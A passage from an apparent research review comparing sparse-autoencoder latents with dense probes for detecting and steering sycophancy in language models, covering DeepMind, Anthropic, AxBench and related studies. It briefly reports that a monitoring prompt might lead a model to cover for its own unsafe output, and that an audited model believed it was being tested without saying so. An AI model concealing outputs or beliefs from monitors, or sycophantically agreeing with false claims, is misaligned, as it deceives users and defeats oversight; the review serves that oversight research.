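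But because of this selection, a probe could succeed by detecting which questions are hard for GPT-4o, without using the answer. Such a probe would miss sycophantic agreement, which occurs on questions the model can answer. The researchers did not test the factual probes on a different kind of data either.

A monitor could use prompted probing here by prompting the model with a question about whether the user's claim is true, then probing its activations. Each check requires extra computation, and the question might itself affect a model that is inclined to please. Tillman and Mossing similarly warn that a monitoring prompt could trigger a model to cover for its own unsafe output. They recommend prompted probes when the extra computation is acceptable, SAE probes when it isn't but a dictionary is available, and plain dense probes otherwise.

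### Newer evidence and better dictionaries

Work on deception, which is closer to sycophancy than harassment is, is consistent with the DeepMind study. Smith and colleagues cite experiments by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which dense probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. Bohacek and colleagues found that their cascading features kept their accuracy in new domains, but they did not test a dense probe there for comparison.

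In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) used individual neurons from the model's own MLPs as detectors, which requires neither labels nor a dictionary. They chose each neuron by reading what activates it and what it contributes to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are not SAE latents, so this result doesn't settle how SAE features compare with probes, but it is further evidence that labels are hard to replace when the target is known.

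Defenders of dictionaries can reply that these studies tested early, imperfect versions of a sound idea. Absorption, for example, could make a latent fail to activate on the kind of case that a new data set contains. Smith and colleagues themselves mention Matryoshka dictionaries as a reason for optimism.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024, including Matryoshka, to see whether they had improved. Newer designs gave slightly better probes on average, but the differences between designs were too irregular for the trend to be statistically significant. Any improvement was too small to change the result.

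Testing each method at its own best layer would be fairer and might also improve the latents' results a little. Kantamneni and colleagues ran most of their tests at layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept could have a clear latent at another layer but only scattered traces at layer 20, and a dense probe can combine such traces more easily than a probe limited to 16 latents.

### Finding faults in the data

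The strongest argument for dictionaries is that they helped the researchers improve the data sets, which the comparison of scores doesn't show. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before they compared the probes, so the dense probe's near-perfect score partly reflects work done with a dictionary. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with dense probes alone.

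Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a data set of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

The researchers then showed that a dense probe could reveal the same fault. They ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it scored punctuation highest. Testing a probe this way takes more effort than looking up a latent in a public dictionary that already includes descriptions. It may also show only the strongest pattern the probe has learned, whereas a list of latents can show several.

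The dictionary can come from a different model than the one the detector will monitor. Smith and colleagues note that researchers can inspect a data set using an open model with a public dictionary, then train a dense probe on another model. For sycophancy, researchers could look for latents that respond to compliments, expert panels or stock apologies in the labelled replies, then correct the data before training the probe.

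### Where the laboratories stand

After these experiments, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They said that their own result alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had also had disappointing results in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They did not call sparse autoencoders useless, and they encouraged work on the method's specific flaws.

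In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still reported that the team's prediction about sparse SAE probes generalising better "by and large seems to have been false". The team considered dictionaries powerful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building a data set to study a known target.

Anthropic has also moved away from trying to explain models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a long-term programme of breaking models down into interpretable components, and a shift over the past year towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is monitoring models' activations directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This increases the need for detectors like those compared here but doesn't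 favour either method.

Anthropic is still researching unsupervised methods. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June includes a new variant, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. A month earlier, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. The researchers used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. An unspoken belief that the user is wrong would be a similar target, but finding one in an audit wouldn't show that the method can detect such beliefs reliably across millions of conversations.

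### What carries over to sycophancy

Probably no single latent will cover sycophantic agreement, just as none covers harmful intent. Training sparse autoencoders on chat data should help here too, because ordinary text contains few examples of an assistant giving in to a user.

The dense probe's near-perfect score on harmful intent is less likely to carry over to sycophancy. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the models probably represent harm clearly. They do not usually train models to detect their own sycophancy. The dense probes tested on sycophancy are also more fragile. Bajwa and Poesio's probe did worse on arithmetic than on facts, and the truth probes of Ying and colleagues barely worked on sycophantic replies. Nobody has shown whether the performance of SAE probes would drop more or less.

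Most of these studies also changed the language, names or style of the prompts. A sycophancy detector faces a more serious change if the user is always wrong in its training data but often right in later conversations, because the accidental link between agreeing with the user and being wrong no longer holds. Anthropic's formatting experiment is the closest equivalent, and the formatting caused errors in both kinds of classifier. The DeepMind researchers removed the accidental patterns they found before comparing the methods. Mueller and colleagues created such patterns on purpose, and dense probes still outperformed SAEs at all but the strongest correlations.

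There is therefore little reason to expect a small set of latents to make up for missing cells in the grid. If the user is always wrong in the training data, a search for the single best latent could easily find one that tracks agreement in general.

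## Whether a direction that detects also controls

A probe or latent that detects sycophantic replies shows that the model's activations contain information about sycophancy, but not that the model uses it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two numbers in a network are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that number alone does not change the output.

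Sycophancy probably has by-products of this kind. A model that is about to give in may also be about to apologise, and a probe could detect the coming apology instead of the sycophancy. The probe would still work as a monitor as long as the two keep occurring together, but steering against its direction might only reduce apologies. In one of the Gemma examples described earlier, steering restored the right answer but left the apology in place, which shows that one can change without the other.

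A direction that isolates sycophancy should let researchers reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones. Percentages can make a direction look more selective than it is when agreement starts near 0% or 100%, as in Vennemeyer and colleagues' main steering experiment. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 50% of the time and with true claims 99.3% of the time, and steering lowers the log-odds of agreeing by 2 in both cases. This equal shift reduces agreement with false claims to about 12%, but agreement with true claims only to about 95%. Buchan points out that the usual tests, which include only false claims, would miss any loss of agreement with true ones.

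### Detection and steering on the same concepts

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to measure detection and control on the same concepts. They took the concepts from a public list of latents and their descriptions, 500 for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and the rest were ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The detection test added harder negative examples that used a related word in a different sense.

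For steering, the Gemma model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while the researchers added the concept's direction to its activations. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

so an answer that fails completely on any of these scores 0. Five instructions served to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. The table gives averages over both models and both layers.

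| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
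| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts about equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. For the SAE, using labels to choose the latent that best separated the training examples, instead of choosing the one with the matching description, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

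The probe may steer poorly because a classifier gives more weight to less noisy signals. Suppose giving in moves the activation equally along u, which later layers use, and p, a by-product, but the unrelated variance along u is nine times as large as along p. The difference in means weights u and p equally, so a step of length 1 moves the activation 0.71 along u. The best linear classifier divides each weight by the variance, which gives the direction u + 9p, so a step of length 1 moves the activation only 0.11 along u. A larger step would compensate, but it would also push the activation further along p. In AxBench, larger steps made answers less relevant to the instruction with every steering method.

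The ranking overstates the weakness of dictionaries. In concept-by-concept comparisons, the difference in means beat the latent with the matching description only 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The descriptions came from an automated pipeline that tends to pick up particular words and miss abstractions, and Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the latents' poor results. Detection was also easy enough that counting words nearly matched the best methods.

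The larger problem with applying AxBench's results to sycophancy is that AxBench scores methods on how well they insert a topic into an answer, whereas reducing sycophancy means removing a behaviour without changing anything else.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench often steered with unsuitable latents. Passing a latent's direction through the model's output layer gives a list of the 20 tokens it promotes most. Arad and colleagues' input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked token on the list. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, the score is the increase in

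(1 − r/V) · p.

In Gemma-2 models, few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent in layer 8 was most active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers.

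Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, using only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. But their own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so much of the gain came from other differences in set-up. Each AxBench concept comes from one latent, so dropping a latent seems to drop its concept too, while the scores for other methods cover all 500 concepts.

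Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further in May 2026 with what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automated descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a detector that flags a post when the latent is active on a large enough share of its tokens. They then scored every pairing of latent and tag with a version of F1 adjusted for how common the tag is:

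F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), where k = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π)).

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the tag's actual frequency. The frequency assumed in the score, π₀, is set to one in a thousand, so false positives lower the score sharply. The analysis excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum.

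On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, which scored 0.58 to 0.60 on the same model in AxBench. That is far above the earlier scores for latents and above the 0.16 to 0.32 for the difference in means, though prompting still did better. When 100 random latents were tested with their public descriptions, they scored about as low as latents had in AxBench, so the choice of latents and names probably accounts for most of the improvement.

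Both the selection and the naming therefore used labels. Jørgensen and Hansen also search for concepts that some latent matches well, whereas AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether a latent can produce it. Their search gives latents the same advantage as in SynthSAEBench. Prompting also did better with the tags than with the AxBench descriptions, so the tags may be easier to steer towards. The study has no difference-in-means direction fitted to the same tags, which would have been a fairer comparison than scores from other concepts.

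Jørgensen and Hansen also set the steering strength separately for each latent. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report in AxBench that they chose it for each concept. The more relevant difference may be that Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions per latent, rather than AxBench's ten, and estimated the result with repeated cross-validation.

Detection and control do not seem to be completely separate. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag precisely were often good at producing its topic. Chosen latents also steered better than random ones when Jørgensen and Hansen kept the public descriptions for both. Choosing latents with labels did not help in AxBench, but AxBench had to find a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches.

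They could not steer Llama-3.1-8B, a model used in much of the sycophancy research, well with its public dictionaries. They also describe steering as controlled damage to the model. In one example, they asked how to say "good evening" in French while amplifying a latent for alcohol. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, and that response received a steering score of 1.5 out of 2. A side effect this irrelevant would count as a failure in a method meant only to reduce sycophancy.

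Groups of latents may steer better than single ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) combined the directions of latents whose average activity differed most between labelled examples. It compared this combined direction with the ordinary difference in means on sentiment, toxicity and conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. The combined direction did better in five of six comparisons. In Llama-2-7B, for instance, it raised the success rate for avoiding toxic text from 63% to 81%, while the difference in means raised it to 68%. It did worse only in Gemma-2-2B on knowledge conflicts, the task closest to sycophancy, where it scored 58% and the difference in means scored 60%.

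Liu and colleagues also found that some sets containing lower-ranked latents steered better than the top 100. They built 32 such sets, each combining the top 50 latents with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. They attribute the improvement partly to feature splitting, since a narrow latent can have a low rank but a useful direction. Adding latents with directions similar to the top ones improved the success rate in every comparison, by anywhere from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points.

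### What a probe reads and what the model uses

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (September 2026) used a dictionary to decompose a truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe, a published truth direction fitted to the activation just before the answer, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

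If the dictionary reconstructs the activation well, the probe's score is approximately

w · x ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a latent's direction matches the probe's. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each latent. The two top-100 lists had 12 latents in common. That is about 20 times as many as expected by chance, but the other 88 latents that best matched the probe were not among the 100 to which the answer was most sensitive.

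They then removed sets of 16 latents and counted how many answers changed.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, including activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

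The latents that best matched the probe's direction moved the probe's score three times as far as the latents high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The model gave a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers don't reflect a general breakdown.

The paper's title suggests a sharper split between detection and control than its results show. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model depends on it to some extent. Removing sixteen latents chosen for their contribution to the probe's score had nearly the same effect. Judging latents by the probe's weights alone would be a mistake, because a latent can align with the probe's direction but rarely be active.

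Controlling the answer also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, partly because the model had originally said "True" to 710 of the statements. But 12% of the "True" answers changed, against 4% of the "False" ones, and factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents affected the model's tendency to say "True" more than its honesty. A sycophancy direction could likewise causally affect a model's answers by changing only how often it says "yes". The study covers one layer of one model and involves instructed lying, so its percentages may not apply to sycophancy.

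### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The October 2026 study by Guo and colleagues explains why activations alone can mislead. Researchers usually find a latent by observing how it varies with a behaviour, then use it by changing it. For a small change, the effect on an output F depends on the gradient. Switching off latent i at one token, for example, changes the output by roughly

−f_i(x) · (d_i · ∇F(x)).

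A latent's effect on the output depends on how active the latent is and how strongly the output responds to its direction. Correlations and activation differences use only the activity. Guo and colleagues prove that such statistics generally can't determine the effect, because they give no information about directions in which the activation varies only when someone intervenes on the model. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds, and calculating it takes only one backward pass per prompt.

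Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple arithmetic. For directions chosen by a statistical importance score, the typical effect of a small step was only 3% to 5% as large as a probe's coefficient implied. When they switched latents off one at a time, the gradient predicted the right sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe's rate is below 50% partly because it read only the last token. Many of the latents were inactive there, so the probe often predicted no effect, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

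Guo and colleagues give a worked example using Gemma-2-9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Latent 102779 ranked first of 39 by the importance score, but switching it off raised the probability only to 0.353. Switching off latent 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards by a rule that favoured their method, and they present it as an illustration. On two similar prompts, about Lebanon and Italy, switching off either latent changed the probability by no more than 0.015.

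Guo and colleagues made a broader comparison, which is better evidence. They chose sets of up to ten latents either by predicted effect or by the difference in average activity between prompts with high and low outputs. On new prompts, the sets chosen by predicted effect had the larger effect in 24 of 28 combinations of model and task. The average advantage was not statistically significant after correction for their five comparisons, and there was no advantage in Gemma-2-2B. A larger effect is also not necessarily better, because the measure doesn't account for whether the output changed in a useful way.

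These results are compatible with those of Tiwari and colleagues, whose latents with the largest gradients had little effect. Tiwari and colleagues left activity out of their ranking, while Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the actual change in the activation. Both studies support considering activity and gradient together. The approximation works only for moderate changes, and it failed for most latents at five times their maximum activity, the strength Templeton and colleagues used for the praise latent in Claude 3 Sonnet.

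### Whether interpretable dictionaries steer better

If readable latents were also good controls, researchers could choose a dictionary by how well people or models can describe its latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) with 90 dictionaries, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe latents and predict which other texts would activate them. To measure steering, they followed the AxBench procedure with 100 latents from each dictionary.

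Kendall's τ between the dictionaries' rankings on interpretability and steering was 0.298. When there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The link was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries (τ = 0.54) and disappeared in those with hundreds of active latents per token. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference once they had chosen latents with labels.

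Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Average steering scores at least doubled, for instance from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they kept whichever subset steered best for each dictionary. Among the selected latents, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

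This comparison of whole dictionaries shows that a high interpretability score is weak evidence that a dictionary will be good for steering. It doesn't show whether a clearly described latent steers better than a vaguely described one in the same dictionary.

### Choosing a sycophancy latent

A latent's description usually summarises the text that activates it, so it may not predict how steering with that latent will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this in Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Increasing a latent for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering with a latent for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for a latent for immigration itself.

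Choosing a latent by its description sometimes worked. Changing one described as considering multiple perspectives reduced several kinds of bias without lowering accuracy. But a latent labelled "sycophancy" might respond to flattery written by the user, and switching it off might only make the model worse at recognising flattery. Researchers therefore need to test any latent chosen this way by changing it and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

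Choosing a latent by its activation difference should work better for detection, as it did in AxBench, but it gives little information about the gradient. It is still a reasonable way to find candidates, such as Sun and colleagues' addressivity latents and Bohacek and colleagues' cascading latents. In both studies, the evidence of control came from intervening on the latents, and neither study measured agreement with users who were right.

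The gradient method could help here because researchers can apply it separately to prompts where the user is right and prompts where the user is wrong. Switching off a latent for agreement in general would lower the log-odds of agreeing in both cases. Switching off a latent that is active only when the model gives in to a false claim would leave other replies unchanged, because the latent is already inactive for them. A fixed steering vector, by contrast, changes the model's activations on every prompt.

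That would be an advantage for dictionaries, if they have such a latent. A dense probe could offer something similar by triggering steering only when its score is high. In either case the signal has to appear before the model commits to an answer, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found the clearest separation only once the answer was complete.
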